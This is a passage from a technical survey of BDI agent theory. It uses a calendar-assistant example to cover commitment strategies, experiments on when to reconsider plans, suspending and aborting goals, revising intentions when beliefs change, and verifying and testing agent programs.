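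GROVE thus handles conflicts of resources and effects together, and the programmer need not anticipate which plans will clash. Leask and colleagues prove that it satisfies four published conditions for rational beliefs and intentions. They also prove that James Harland and colleagues' 2014 model of the stages a goal passes through permits everything a GROVE agent does, provided that the agent's actions never fail and nothing else changes the environment. Harland's model also permits behaviour that GROVE excludes as irrational, because the model does not specify how the agent should deliberate.

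The proofs describe an ideal agent. GROVE covers only achievement goals and assumes that every action has its intended effect, so asking Ben to move would always work. Leask and colleagues give no practical way to find the preferred runs among the enormous number of possible runs, though they suggest limiting how far ahead the agent looks. SA could serve as an approximation where more goals are always better. The programmer must also supply the preferences. If these do not rank one run above another, GROVE allows the agent to choose either, even if one achieves much less.

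## When an agent should keep, suspend or drop a goal

A GROVE agent reviews its goals on every cycle, which takes time. While the calendar assistant considers whether the project meeting is still worth booking, someone else may take the free hour. But an assistant that never reviews its goals may spend a week negotiating a time for a meeting that nobody wants any more. An agent's commitment strategy is its rule for when to give up an intention.

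### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff state three such strategies as axioms. Here φ stands for "the meeting is in every calendar":

```
Blind           INTEND(inevitable ◇φ)  →
                   inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ)  U  BEL(φ) )

Single-minded   INTEND(inevitable ◇φ)  →
                   inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ)  U  (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)) )

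Open-minded     INTEND(inevitable ◇φ)  →
                   inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ)  U  (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)) )
```

A blind assistant keeps its intention until it believes the meeting is in every calendar. A single-minded assistant may also give up once it no longer believes this is possible, and an open-minded one may give up once the meeting is no longer one of its goals. "Until" is weaker here than in the earlier table of operators because it also allows the agent to keep the intention for ever.

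Suppose the assistant starts arranging the meeting on Monday. If Ben, who has to attend, leaves the company on Tuesday, the meeting becomes impossible. If Ben stays but the user cancels the project, the meeting is still possible but no longer wanted.

| Assistant | Ben leaves: the meeting is impossible | The user cancels: the meeting is unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps trying | Keeps trying, and may book it |
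| Single-minded | Drops the intention | Keeps trying, and may book it |
| Open-minded | Drops the intention | Drops the intention |

The open-minded axiom has no condition about impossibility, but under strong realism the assistant loses the goal once it stops believing the meeting is possible.

The table treats the axioms as rules in a program. In the full logic, an agent that intends something must also have it as a goal and believe that it is possible, so the stubborn agents are odder than they appear in the table. A blind assistant must keep believing that the meeting is possible, whatever it hears about Ben. A single-minded assistant must keep the meeting as a goal as long as it believes the meeting is possible, whatever the user says.

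Rao and Georgeff also assume that every agent eventually gives up each of its intentions. A blindly committed assistant can do so only once it believes that the meeting is in every calendar, so Rao and Georgeff can prove that it will eventually believe this. If its beliefs are always true, the meeting will get into every calendar. As with Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest, this conclusion comes from the assumption. Rao and Georgeff concede that the proof holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. For single-minded and open-minded agents, the theorem also requires the belief or the goal to last until the agent succeeds, which no agent can guarantee.

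A more useful result holds for a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and, after each one, still believes what it expected to believe. In a world without surprises, such an agent will come to believe that it has succeeded. The agent can also follow this reasoning, so it knows that its success depends on continuing to act. This avoids the "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent predicts that its intention will succeed, concludes that nothing remains to be done, and drops the intention.

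An agent can also mix strategies, and Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. Such an assistant would abandon the meeting when the user lost interest, but once it had decided to free an hour by asking Ben, it would not look for a better method while that one could still work. An assistant that serves a user needs to be open-minded at least about ends, or it will book meetings that the user has cancelled.

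The axioms do not specify how often an agent should check its beliefs and goals, so an open-minded assistant that checks once a week can still spend days working on a meeting that has been cancelled.

### Bold and cautious agents on a grid

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff investigated how often an agent should reconsider. They simplified Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had described a year earlier in *Introducing the Tileworld*. The original agent pushes tiles into holes, but Kinny and Georgeff removed the tiles, so their agent scores by walking to a hole. Holes appear and disappear at random. The agent always knows where they are and plans a route to one at a time.

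A cautious agent reconsiders after every step, and a bold agent only when it has finished its plan. Other agents reconsider after a fixed number of steps. An agent's effectiveness is its score divided by the highest possible score. The experimenter can vary the rate of change (the number of steps the world takes for each step of the agent) and the time the agent needs to form a plan.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes as long as four steps. A bold agent, which plans only once, reaches the hole in the time it takes to walk 4 + 10 = 14 steps. A cautious agent, which plans again before every step, needs 10 × (4 + 1) = 50. But if the hole disappears just after they set out, the bold agent walks ten steps for nothing, while the cautious agent turns to another hole at once.

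In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani summarises the results, which show that bold agents did best when the world changed slowly and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Cariani would rather call the bold agents stubborn, since changing one's plans can be the bolder course.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, compared bold and cautious agents on a 20-by-20 grid, at rates of change from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above that. The bold agent's early lead is odd, because replanning took the cautious agent no time. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan in a stable world. Increasing planning time to four steps reduced the cautious agent's performance more than the bold agent's.

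In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack used a richer version of Tileworld, in which the agent also had to maintain its fuel, build stockpiles of tiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. The agents used the filter that Bratman, Israel and Pollack had proposed, set to 14 strengths. Pollack tested each strength at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time steps for each combination.

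The most committed agent generally did better than the least committed one, and the difference was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because an agent could sometimes complete every task, and both agents failed at almost everything in the fastest. Between these extremes, the advantage of commitment rose and then fell as the rate increased. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. As more options arise, the filter saves more deliberation, but each missed opportunity matters more because the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks.

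In Pollack's tests, commitment never became a disadvantage, even in the fastest worlds, where Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did best. This may be partly because the richer world gave the agents more to deliberate about, so frequent reconsideration took more time. The filter may also have helped, because its override can let through an important option that a bold agent would ignore until it completed its plan.

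### Deciding whether to deliberate

A designer who chooses a fixed policy has to know in advance how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent decide during the run, using a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as another action with a value of its own. The agent deliberates only if it estimates that doing so is worth more than taking the next step of its plan. In Tileworld, this becomes a comparison of distances:

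```
continue with the plan if

                                    average distance to a square on the grid
  distance to the intended hole  <  ------------------------------------------------
                                    estimated number of new holes since last review
```

Suppose the intended hole is four steps away and the average distance is ten. If the agent estimates that two holes have appeared since its last review, the right-hand side is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so the agent continues. If it estimates three, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so the agent deliberates.

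When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness came close to the bold agent's, although it made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge therefore judge the adaptive agent to be better, which is fair only where making fewer moves is an advantage. The adaptive agent also became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. More can change while an agent is making a long plan, so it may need to review the result sooner.

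The method assumes that the agent knows how fast the world changes and that this rate stays constant. A calendar assistant would need to know how often people change their diaries, and its estimate would be wrong in the week before a holiday. Schut and Wooldridge acknowledged that these assumptions are demanding and planned to have the agent learn the rate from experience.

Cariani objects that the comparison leaves out much of what matters, including how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are. The comparison would also have to change if the agent had a different task, such as reaching a certain total as early as possible. But estimating the full value of every option would take almost as much effort as deliberating, so the agent would save little.

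Cariani proposes that the agent look only at features it can assess at almost no cost. It should reconsider an intention if an incompatible option is much better in at least one of these features:

```
feature(alternative)  −  feature(current choice)  >  threshold for that feature
```

For the assistant, one feature might be the requester's seniority. The rule makes the override in Bratman's design more definite, but Cariani has not yet compared it with other policies in simulations. The rule also works only when there is a rival option, so if the user loses interest in the meeting and nothing else competes for the hour, it triggers no review unless the designer counts doing nothing as an option.

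### How far the grid results generalise

All these policies are shortcuts, and *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, by Simari and Parsons, investigates how much worse they do than the best possible behaviour. It uses Markov decision processes, a method that can work out the best action for every possible state in advance. On a grid with n squares on each side, the agent can be in any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole. This gives n² × 2^(n²) states, or about a million for a 4-by-4 grid and about 10¹⁶ for a 7-by-7 grid.

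Simari and Parsons could not solve larger grids exactly, so they used approximations, such as considering only the three nearest holes. On the 7-by-7 grid, their best approximation did better than an adaptive BDI agent, even when the BDI agent's planning took no time. On a 20-by-20 grid, the BDI agent did much better when the world changed slowly, and it never did worse. The approximations considered only a small part of the larger grid, so this result partly reflects how much information each agent used. Still, the comparison suggests that commitment is most useful when a problem is too large for the agent to calculate the best action.

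Pollack describes Tileworld as a "highly artificial environment", kept simple on purpose so that experimenters can change one factor at a time. The general finding, that the value of commitment depends on the pace of change and the resources deliberation uses, should hold elsewhere, because any agent has limited resources for deliberation. The crossover at a rate of 28 is specific to one grid and one way of choosing holes, so a designer cannot use it to decide how often a calendar assistant should review its goals.

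The grid also contains nobody who depends on the agent's plans. If the assistant moves a meeting five times in a morning, each change may be an improvement, but the participants have to rearrange their day every time. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) shows why this omission matters more as planning takes fewer resources. In its model, an agent that can replan without using any resources should do so at every disturbance, as long as a new plan is better than giving up and changing plans doesn't disrupt coordination with others. Avoiding that disruption is then the only reason to commit to a plan. *Learning When to Plan* (2025), which concerns agents built on language models, also counts the computation, delay and erratic behaviour that excessive replanning can cause.

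### Stopping a goal safely

A Tileworld agent that abandons a hole loses some steps but has nothing to undo. A calendar assistant may have asked people to move engagements or reserved a room, and those arrangements remain if it simply drops the goal. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) therefore specifies how an agent can drop, abort, suspend and resume each common type of goal.

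*Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, an earlier version of this work by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, illustrates the operations with robots that search for survivors of an air crash. A robot called Alpha suspends its search when it finds someone with a broken leg, and resumes it once the survivor is at the base. Later, it sets out to help another robot, but aborts that goal when it learns that the survivor is already safe. After a third rescue, Alpha could resume its search, but it has only thirty minutes of battery life left and the journey would take at least fifteen, so it recharges first.

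Each of Alpha's goals is pending, waiting, active or suspended. Only maintenance goals use the waiting state, in which the agent monitors a condition without acting. If the agent suspends a maintenance goal during a repair, it aborts the repair. When it resumes the goal, it returns to monitoring the condition, so it does not continue a repair that may no longer be needed.

A second article works out what happens to the plans and subgoals beneath a goal. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, take the example of Alice, who is writing a conference paper with help from a software assistant called CALO. Her company requires a paper number and her manager's clearance. The tree shows CALO's progress and the clean-up steps attached to its plans:

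```
GOAL  support the manuscript submission
 |
 +-- PLAN                                  on abort:   cancel the paper number
       +-- get a paper number              (complete)
       +-- follow work on the abstract     (complete)
       +-- SUBGOAL  obtain clearance       (in progress)
       |     +-- PLAN                      on suspend: cancel the clearance request
       |           |                       on resume:  send the request again
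       |           |                       on abort:   cancel the clearance request
       |           +-- send the request    (complete)
       |           +-- wait for a response (in progress)
       |           +-- check that the response is positive
       +-- SUBGOAL  follow work on paper   (in progress)
       +-- SUBGOAL  handle the submission
```

Alice first has something more important to do and tells CALO to suspend the submission. CALO stops following her work on the paper and cancels the clearance request, because the company holds clearances only for work in progress. It keeps the paper number. When Alice returns to the paper, CALO sends the request again. Later, she learns that she can't travel to the conference and tells CALO to abort the submission. CALO then cancels both the clearance request and the paper number.

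None of these steps reverses an earlier action. CALO cannot unsend the request, so it sends a cancellation. Harland and colleagues attach such steps to whole plans instead of single actions, partly because this is less work for the agent.

### Why aborting and suspending run in opposite directions

To abort the submission, CALO first works down the tree to find everything in progress, and then cleans up from the bottom:

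1. It runs the clean-up for the clearance plan, which cancels the request.
2. It stops the plan for following Alice's work on the paper, which has no special clean-up.
3. It drops the two subgoals that these plans served.
4. It runs the clean-up for the main plan, which cancels the paper number.
5. It drops the goal of supporting the submission.

A parent can clean up only once its children have finished doing so, because they may still need something that the parent's clean-up would remove. For example, if the message cancelling the clearance request had to quote the paper number, CALO could not send a valid message after cancelling the number.

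CALO suspends a goal from the top down because the parent's instructions may determine what should happen to its children. It first marks the goal and everything beneath it as inactive, so that no work continues in the meantime, and then suspends each level in turn. A plan's suspend method can pause the plan, abort it or let it finish. Aborting makes sense if the work is easy to redo, and finishing if it is quick and uses no scarce resources. If CALO suspended the children first, it might cancel a clearance request that the parent plan would have allowed to continue.

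Aborting a plan is different from aborting its goal. Suppose Alice gets a promotion and no longer needs her manager's permission to publish. CALO aborts its plan for obtaining clearance and cancels the request, but it keeps the goal. It then uses a plan for senior staff, which only involves registering a form.

### Why resuming needs a fresh decision

A programmer can attach a condition to a suspended goal to specify when the agent should consider resuming it. When the condition becomes true, the agent decides whether to resume the goal, abort it or keep it suspended. For example, if the travel money has run out since Alice put the paper aside, CALO should abort the submission. If a more important goal becomes ready at the same time and needs the same resources, the submission may have to stay suspended.

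Even if the goal is still worthwhile, the old plan may no longer suit the situation. By default, the agent checks the condition that must hold throughout the plan and, if it is false, aborts the plan and looks for an alternative. A plan can also have its own resume method, which might reacquire a resource or adapt the plan to new circumstances.

Harland and colleagues define all this in an extended version of the language CAN. They show how to translate a program with these methods into ordinary plans, with only a small addition that lets the agent wait for a condition, so the same approach could work in other languages with rules like those of AgentSpeak. Jason can already suspend and resume goals, but its programmers must write and call the clean-up steps themselves.

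The 2015 article covers only achievement goals and does not prove that the method has its intended properties, although a prototype runs the manuscript example. Harland and colleagues also leave open why and when an agent should suspend or abort a goal. A designer could use one of Rao and Georgeff's strategies or an adaptive policy to decide, but these were designed for giving up or reviewing intentions and do not determine when suspending is better than aborting.

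The method also assumes that clean-up steps always finish successfully. If one fails, the agent stops running it without considering what to do instead. If the message cancelling Alice's clearance request never reaches her manager, CALO could still cancel the paper number and drop the goal, leaving the manager to review a paper that Alice no longer plans to submit.

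## How goals should change when beliefs change

Commitment strategies do not determine what should happen to an agent's other goals when it drops an intention, or whether it should readopt the intention if the reason for dropping it goes away. Suppose the calendar assistant has arranged the project meeting for Tuesday at ten in Room 4. On Monday morning the building manager announces that the room will be closed on Tuesday, so the assistant drops the plan to meet there. That afternoon the manager says the room will be open after all.

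Logicians have a well-developed theory of how beliefs should change in response to such messages. Several groups have tried to extend it to goals, and their theories differ on whether the meeting goes back to Room 4.

### Minimal change

The standard theory is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It consists of conditions, or postulates, that any rational revision of beliefs should meet. Let K be the agent's beliefs, K\*A its beliefs after accepting A, and Cn(X) everything that follows logically from X. The main postulates, condensed from the list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates*, are:

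```
Success               A ∈ K*A
Consistency           K*A is consistent if K and A are
Equivalence           if A and B are logically equivalent, then K*A = K*B
No needless change    if ¬A ∉ K, then K*A = Cn(K ∪ {A})
```

If new information is consistent with the agent's beliefs, the agent adds it, draws the consequences and gives up nothing. Otherwise, it must give up some of its beliefs. Suppose the assistant believes that the east wing will be open on Tuesday and that Room 4 is open whenever the east wing is. When it hears that Room 4 will be closed that day, it must give up at least one of these beliefs. The postulates do not determine which, so the agent needs an order of preference among its beliefs. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, find that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain one. They also point out that AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst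 case, which makes exact revision impractical for large sets of beliefs.

New information can be a good reason to change a goal even when it contradicts nothing. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) describes a traveller who plans to take a taxi to a Paris airport, early enough for a good lunch there, and then fly to London. A friend in London then promises dinner at a fine restaurant. The taxi and the lunch are still possible, but they are no longer worth the money, so the traveller does better to take the bus and bring some food.

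Giving up a goal also differs from giving up a belief, because the goal may still be wanted. An assistant that learns Room 4 will be closed has no further use for its belief that the room would be open. If it gives up the meeting planned there, the user may want that meeting as much as before.

### Postulates for beliefs, desires and intentions

In 2007, Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge described procedures for revising intentions together with beliefs, and a logic to characterise the results. Grant and colleagues took the AGM route and wrote postulates. Their agent has beliefs B, desires D, intentions I, a function v that gives a value to every set of desires, and a function c that gives a cost to sets of actions. Each intention pairs an action with the result it should achieve. The benefit of a set of intentions is the value of the desires it would satisfy minus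 the cost of its actions. A rational agent meets five conditions:

```
A1   B is consistent
A2   the agent believes that each action in I is possible and would achieve its result
A3   the results in I are consistent with each other
A4   the agent does not already believe any of these results
A5   no other set of intentions that meets A2–A4 has a higher benefit
```

When the agent accepts a new belief f, its new state must satisfy these postulates:

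```
B′ = B revised by f        (an AGM-style revision)
D′ = D,  v′ = v,  c′ = c
B′, D′, I′, v′ and c′ together meet A1–A5
I′ is as close to I as the other postulates allow
```

Closeness means keeping as many of the old intentions as possible and, if two sets keep equally many, choosing the smaller.

Suppose the user values a team discussion of the project at 60, and a discussion in person at 100.

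| Intentions | Value | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet in Room 4 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Hold a video call | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Do both | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant starts with the meeting in Room 4. When the room closes, condition A2 rules out the first and third rows, so the assistant switches to the video call. When the room reopens, all four rows are available again, and A5 requires the assistant to go back to Room 4. The assistant returns to the meeting because it kept its desire for it and compares every option afresh.

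The assistant's earlier goals affect its choice only if there is a tie. If meeting in person brought the total to just 70, the room and the call would each have a benefit of 50. After the reopening, the assistant would stay with the call, because that would change its goals less. An assistant that had heard neither announcement would still plan to meet in Room 4, even though it had the same beliefs and desires.

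An intention can also come from outside, for example as an order. If some optimal set already contains the intention, the agent switches to that set. Otherwise it has to change something else until obeying becomes the rational choice:

| Obstacle | What the agent changes | The traveller's case |
|---|---|---|
| It does not believe the action would work | Its beliefs | A spouse asks for a present from the airport, and the traveller comes to believe that buying one there is possible |
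| The action costs too much | The cost, which falls to zero | The boss says to take a taxi, and the traveller treats the taxi as free |
| The result serves no desire | Its desires, adding one worth as much as all the others together | The boss wants a call to a customer to set up a meeting, and the traveller now values that meeting at 1,100 |

Changing the belief is the riskiest of these. If the user insisted on Room 4 while it was closed, the assistant could come to believe that the meeting could be held there. Grant and colleagues justify changing the belief by assuming that whoever gives the order knows more than the agent, which would be a poor assumption about a user who hasn't read the building manager's message.

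Condition A5 is also hard to check. Grant and colleagues prove that deciding whether a better set of intentions exists is NP-complete, even if revising the beliefs takes a single step. All known methods for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The only algorithm Grant and colleagues offer tests every set of executable intentions. Restricting the search is hard too. In an example with only two possible intentions, four small changes of belief lead to all four possible sets. Marcus Huber's JAM, an earlier working system, makes a much simpler comparison, choosing the applicable plan with the highest utility.

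### Intentions as entries in a database

Yoav Shoham's *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009) instead describes a planner that decides what to do and a database that stores the resulting beliefs and intentions and keeps them compatible. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham published a first formal version in 2010. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), by van Zee, Doder and colleagues, contains the fullest version.

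An intention in the database is a pair (a, t), an action and the time at which the agent will perform it, with only one action allowed at a time. Once "meet in Room 4" is in the database for Tuesday at ten, the planner may build on its expected results, for instance by ordering lunch for afterwards. The agent doesn't have to believe that the room will be open, as long as it doesn't believe that the room will be closed. This suits an agent that schedules actions before working out every detail.

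The database must also be coherent, which means that the agent considers it possible to carry out all its intentions. Suppose it intends action a at time 1 and action b at time 3:

```
Cohere(I)  =  ◇ ( pre(a, x, b) for some action x )
```

Here pre(a, x, b) means that the conditions hold for performing a, x and b in that order from time 1, and ◇ means that this is true in some future the agent considers possible. The condition has to cover the whole sequence. Icard and colleagues had required only a possible future in which the conditions for each action were true, but van Zee, Dastani and colleagues showed in 2015 that this definition was too weak. Under it, a household robot that can afford either food or cleaning equipment, but not both, could intend to buy both, since it would have enough money for each in a future where it bought nothing.

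When the planner submits something new, the database revises its beliefs first, without regard to its intentions. This prevents wishful thinking, so an order to meet in Room 4 could not convince the assistant that the room was open. The database then revises its intentions. If ψ stands for the revised beliefs, I for the old intentions and i for the new one, the resulting set I′ must meet five postulates:

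```
P1   (ψ, I′) is coherent
P2   if (ψ, {i}) is coherent, then i ∈ I′
P3   if (ψ, I ∪ {i}) is coherent, then I ∪ {i} ⊆ I′
P4   I′ ⊆ I ∪ {i}
P5   no coherent set I″ satisfies  I′ ⊂ I″ ⊆ I ∪ {i}
```

P2 gives the newest intention priority. P3 and P4 together are the counterpart of AGM's rule against needless change, and P5 prevents the database from discarding more than it must. Van Zee and colleagues prove that, up to a fixed time limit, a procedure satisfies these postulates and the AGM ones exactly when it works in two stages. It first selects the most plausible models in which the new belief is true, then uses a selection function to choose a set of intentions that meets the postulates.

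The first announcement makes the meeting in Room 4 incoherent with the assistant's beliefs, so the database discards it. After the second announcement, P4 allows only intentions that are already in the database or that the planner has just submitted. The meeting is neither, so it stays out until the planner submits it again.

The beliefs, by contrast, recover completely. For successive revisions, van Zee and colleagues adopt a postulate by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, under which an agent that receives a message contradicting an earlier one ends up with the beliefs it would have had if the earlier one had never arrived. If the assistant first believed that the room would be open, it ends Monday with the beliefs it began with, but without the meeting.

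The difference comes from Shoham's division of labour, in which the database records what the agent will do and when, while the planner keeps the reasons. Van Zee and colleagues deliberately left goals out of the database. They note that information about goals would let an agent replace a lost intention instead of just discarding it, but that the database would then do part of the planner's work.

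The rule against restoring intentions can also make an agent lose an intention it never needed to give up. In an example from the 2020 article, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it forms an intention to see a film at the time it had planned to eat. If the new belief and the new intention arrive together, P5 requires the agent to keep the dentist visit and add the film. If the belief arrives first, the database may keep the meal and drop the dentist visit. The film then replaces the meal, but the dentist visit is not restored, even though it is compatible with the film.

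Coherence does not restrict which actions fill the gaps between intentions. If the robot could afford both purchases only by robbing a bank in between, the database would accept both and predict the robbery. The suggested remedy is to add the belief that the robot will never rob a bank, or to remove robbery from the actions available to it. The designer also has to decide which intentions to drop first when the robot cannot keep them all. The only worked-out procedure keeps the newest intention and then favours the earliest actions, so it could keep a routine call on Tuesday and drop a board meeting on Friday.

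A program can always determine whether a formula in this logic could be true, but van Zee and colleagues leave open how long that takes. The same question for a closely related logic is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The nearest thing to an implementation is Timeful, a calendar application that builds on these ideas. Shoham developed it with Jacob Banks and Dan Ariely, and Google bought it in 2015. Shoham sees a direct link between the 2009 article and the company's success. Timeful's success supports the idea of storing intentions as entries with times, but it does not test the postulates, which came later.

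### Goals in order of priority

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, keep every goal until the agent explicitly drops it, even if the goal is impossible or conflicts with another. The agent ranks its goals and, after every event, works out which ones to pursue. If Gₙ is the set of futures that satisfy the goal at level n, with level 1 the most important, the calculation is roughly:

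```
C₀  =  all futures that are possible as far as the agent knows
Cₙ  =  Cₙ₋₁ ∩ Gₙ     if some future belongs to both
Cₙ  =  Cₙ₋₁          otherwise: the goal at level n is inactive for now
```

In their example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order. It knows that a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, and it then goes bankrupt.

| Goal | Before the bankruptcy | Afterwards |
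|---|---|---|
| Always be rich | Active | Inactive, because it is impossible |
| Get a PhD | Inactive, because it conflicts with being rich | Active |
| Always be happy | Active | Inactive, because it conflicts with the PhD |

The PhD becomes a goal again because the goal that blocked it has become impossible. But the agent also stops pursuing happiness, even though happiness is still possible and the agent never decided to drop it. Khan and Lespérance describe this as maximising utility, but only the ranking of the goals matters. A goal at level 2 outweighs all lower-priority goals combined, whereas Grant's value function can make several small desires together worth more than a large one.

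The published logic for this method can't represent the story of Room 4, in which the assistant should rank the meeting in the room above a video call, switch to the call when the room closes, and switch back when it reopens. The logic deals with knowledge instead of belief, and whatever an agent knows is true. If the assistant knew on Monday morning that the room would be closed on Tuesday, no later message could make the meeting possible. If it knew only that the room was closed for the moment and might reopen, the meeting would never have counted as impossible and would have stayed the active goal throughout.

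Khan and Lespérance expect much of their work to extend to beliefs, which can be wrong, but leave this for later. With that extension, the goal would return because the assistant would still have it on its list. The existing logic does cover a slightly different case, in which a higher-priority board meeting takes Room 4 and then becomes impossible. The project meeting would then become active again.

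An earlier proposal by Célia da Costa Pereira and colleagues, which Khan and Lespérance review, uses rules to restore goals. When beliefs change, the agent removes every desire that no rule still supports and adds those that a rule now supports. If the assistant had a rule for holding project meetings in Room 4 whenever the room was open, the desire would disappear with the first announcement and return with the second. The proposal's postulates also give new desires less priority than P2 does, since a new desire is sure to displace the intentions it conflicts with only if the agent likes it at least as much as each of them.

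### When is going back worth the trouble?

If the building manager changes the announcement four more times on Monday, an assistant that follows Grant's postulates moves the participants between the room and the video call each time. A version of Khan and Lespérance's logic with beliefs would do the same. Like GROVE, these designs recompute the best set of goals whenever something changes. The database discards the meeting once and doesn't disturb the participants again, but the user may end up with no meeting.

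Grant and colleagues give good reasons for changing intentions as little as possible. It takes less effort and makes the agent easier for others to predict and coordinate with. Under their postulates, however, these reasons count for little, because closeness to the old intentions only breaks ties between sets of equal benefit. In the Room 4 example, returning to the room gains 30. If each of six participants had to rearrange their morning at a cost of 6, the total of 36 would exceed the gain. The cost function depends on the actions in the new set, not on the arrangements they replace, so a designer would have to adjust the costs after every change to account for this.

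Khan and Lespérance acknowledge a trade-off between having the best set of goals and staying committed to the current one. They concede that constant optimisation may waste resources and would like a version that reconsiders chosen goals only under specific conditions. They prefer to define ideal rationality before deciding where an agent should fall short of it, and they give no complexity result or implementation.

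For a calendar assistant, forgetting the meeting is probably the worse fault, because the user would have to notice that the room had reopened. Harland and colleagues' method would let the assistant avoid this without searching through every set of intentions. The assistant could suspend the meeting in Room 4 and attach the condition "the room is open". When the condition became true, it would compare the room with the video call, taking into account the effort of telling everyone again. It would still miss opportunities that no condition covers, such as a better room becoming free on another floor.

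## Whether explicit goals make an agent easier to predict and control

The basic case for explicit goals is that people can question, check and stop an agent whose goals they can read. Suppose the user notices that the project meeting is no longer in Room 4 and wants to know what the calendar assistant is doing about it. If the assistant has suspended the goal and stored a condition for resuming it, the user can look up both. The user can also read the success condition to see whether the assistant is trying to make the meeting happen or only to send invitations, and can tell it to drop the goal.

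Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) also argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous system may have to account for its choices after an accident or near miss, ideally in terms of the information it had and what it was trying to achieve. A BDI program records both.

A reader can learn more from an agent's recorded goals in some agent languages than in others. In examples from de Silva and colleagues, the declarative goal `on(block1, block2) ∧ on(block2, block3)` describes a finished stack, which anyone can compare with the blocks on the table, while the procedural goal `pickup(block1)` only names a task.

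### Proving what an agent will choose

Model checking proves that a system has some property by exploring all its possible executions. Dennis and colleagues apply it to systems that combine a control system, which handles continuous processes, with a BDI agent, which makes the decisions a pilot or operator would otherwise make. Their examples are urban search and rescue, satellites in low Earth orbit and adaptive cruise control.

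A common alternative is to model both parts together as a hybrid automaton, a machine whose states contain equations for continuous change. Such models scale badly as the decisions become more complex. Dennis and colleagues therefore check the agent separately and replace properties of the world with properties of the agent's beliefs, with B again standing for belief:

```
              About the world      About the agent
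Safety        □ ¬bad               □ B ¬bad
Success       ◇ good               ◇ B good
```

For the assistant, "bad" might be two meetings at the same hour. The success condition of a stored goal can serve as "good". Applied to the assistant, the method has four steps:

1. List everything the assistant can learn from outside, such as whether Ben agrees to move, whether an hour is free and whether the calendar server reports success.
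2. Have the model checker supply every combination of this information at every turn and follow the assistant's choices. Three yes-or-no items give 8 combinations per turn and 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences over five turns.
3. Add assumptions where the property needs them. The assistant will not always come to believe that the meeting is booked, because in some sequences Ben refuses for ever. But it may be possible to prove that it will if an hour eventually becomes free and the server then accepts the booking.
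4. Combine the result with separate analyses of the control system or of other agents.

The second step requires no model of how people in the office behave, so anything proved this way holds for any information the assistant receives. However, it requires exploring a large number of states. The third step makes the assumptions visible, whereas in a detailed model of the office, even the people who built it could miss them.

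For some languages, a checker can work on the program itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes one called AJPF, which checks agents written in the BDI language GWENDOLEN. It examines the agent's code before the agent runs, so it does not slow the agent down. A typical property to check is that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. Dennis and colleagues note that checking a program directly is usually much slower than checking a model of it, although it removes the risk that the model differs from the program.

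Like the proof about GOAL's bookshop agent, these proofs concern what the agent believes and decides, not what happens in the world. An agent can also pass because it lacks information. If an assistant's language treats anything missing from its beliefs as false, and the assistant never looks for double bookings, it will always believe there are none. The designer needs separate evidence that the assistant's beliefs match the calendar and that its actions have their intended effects.

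The two properties refer to beliefs but not goals, so a model checker can also prove them for an agent whose goals are only events. An explicit goal helps mainly by providing a condition to check.

### Counting the possible runs

Most developers test their programs instead of proving things about them. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculate how many tests it would take to cover every possible run of a BDI program. Suppose the assistant has the goal of finding a room for the meeting, and two plans of two actions each:

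```
GOAL  the meeting has a room
 +-- PLAN A   A1 request Room 4         A2 confirm Room 4
 +-- PLAN B   B1 request a hotel room   B2 confirm the hotel room
```

Each plan can go three ways: both actions succeed, the first fails, or the first succeeds and the second fails. If the assistant tries only one plan, there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible runs, of which two succeed and four fail.

Now let the assistant try the other plan after a failure. The two successful runs stay the same. Each of the four failed runs continues with the other plan, which can again go three ways. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 longer runs, and 14 in all:

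| | Successful runs | Failed runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Other plan after a failure | 2 + 4 = 6 | 8 | 14 |

For a goal with j plans, each of which can succeed in s ways and fail in f ways, the general formulas are:

```
One plan only              successes  =  j·s
                           failures   =  j·f

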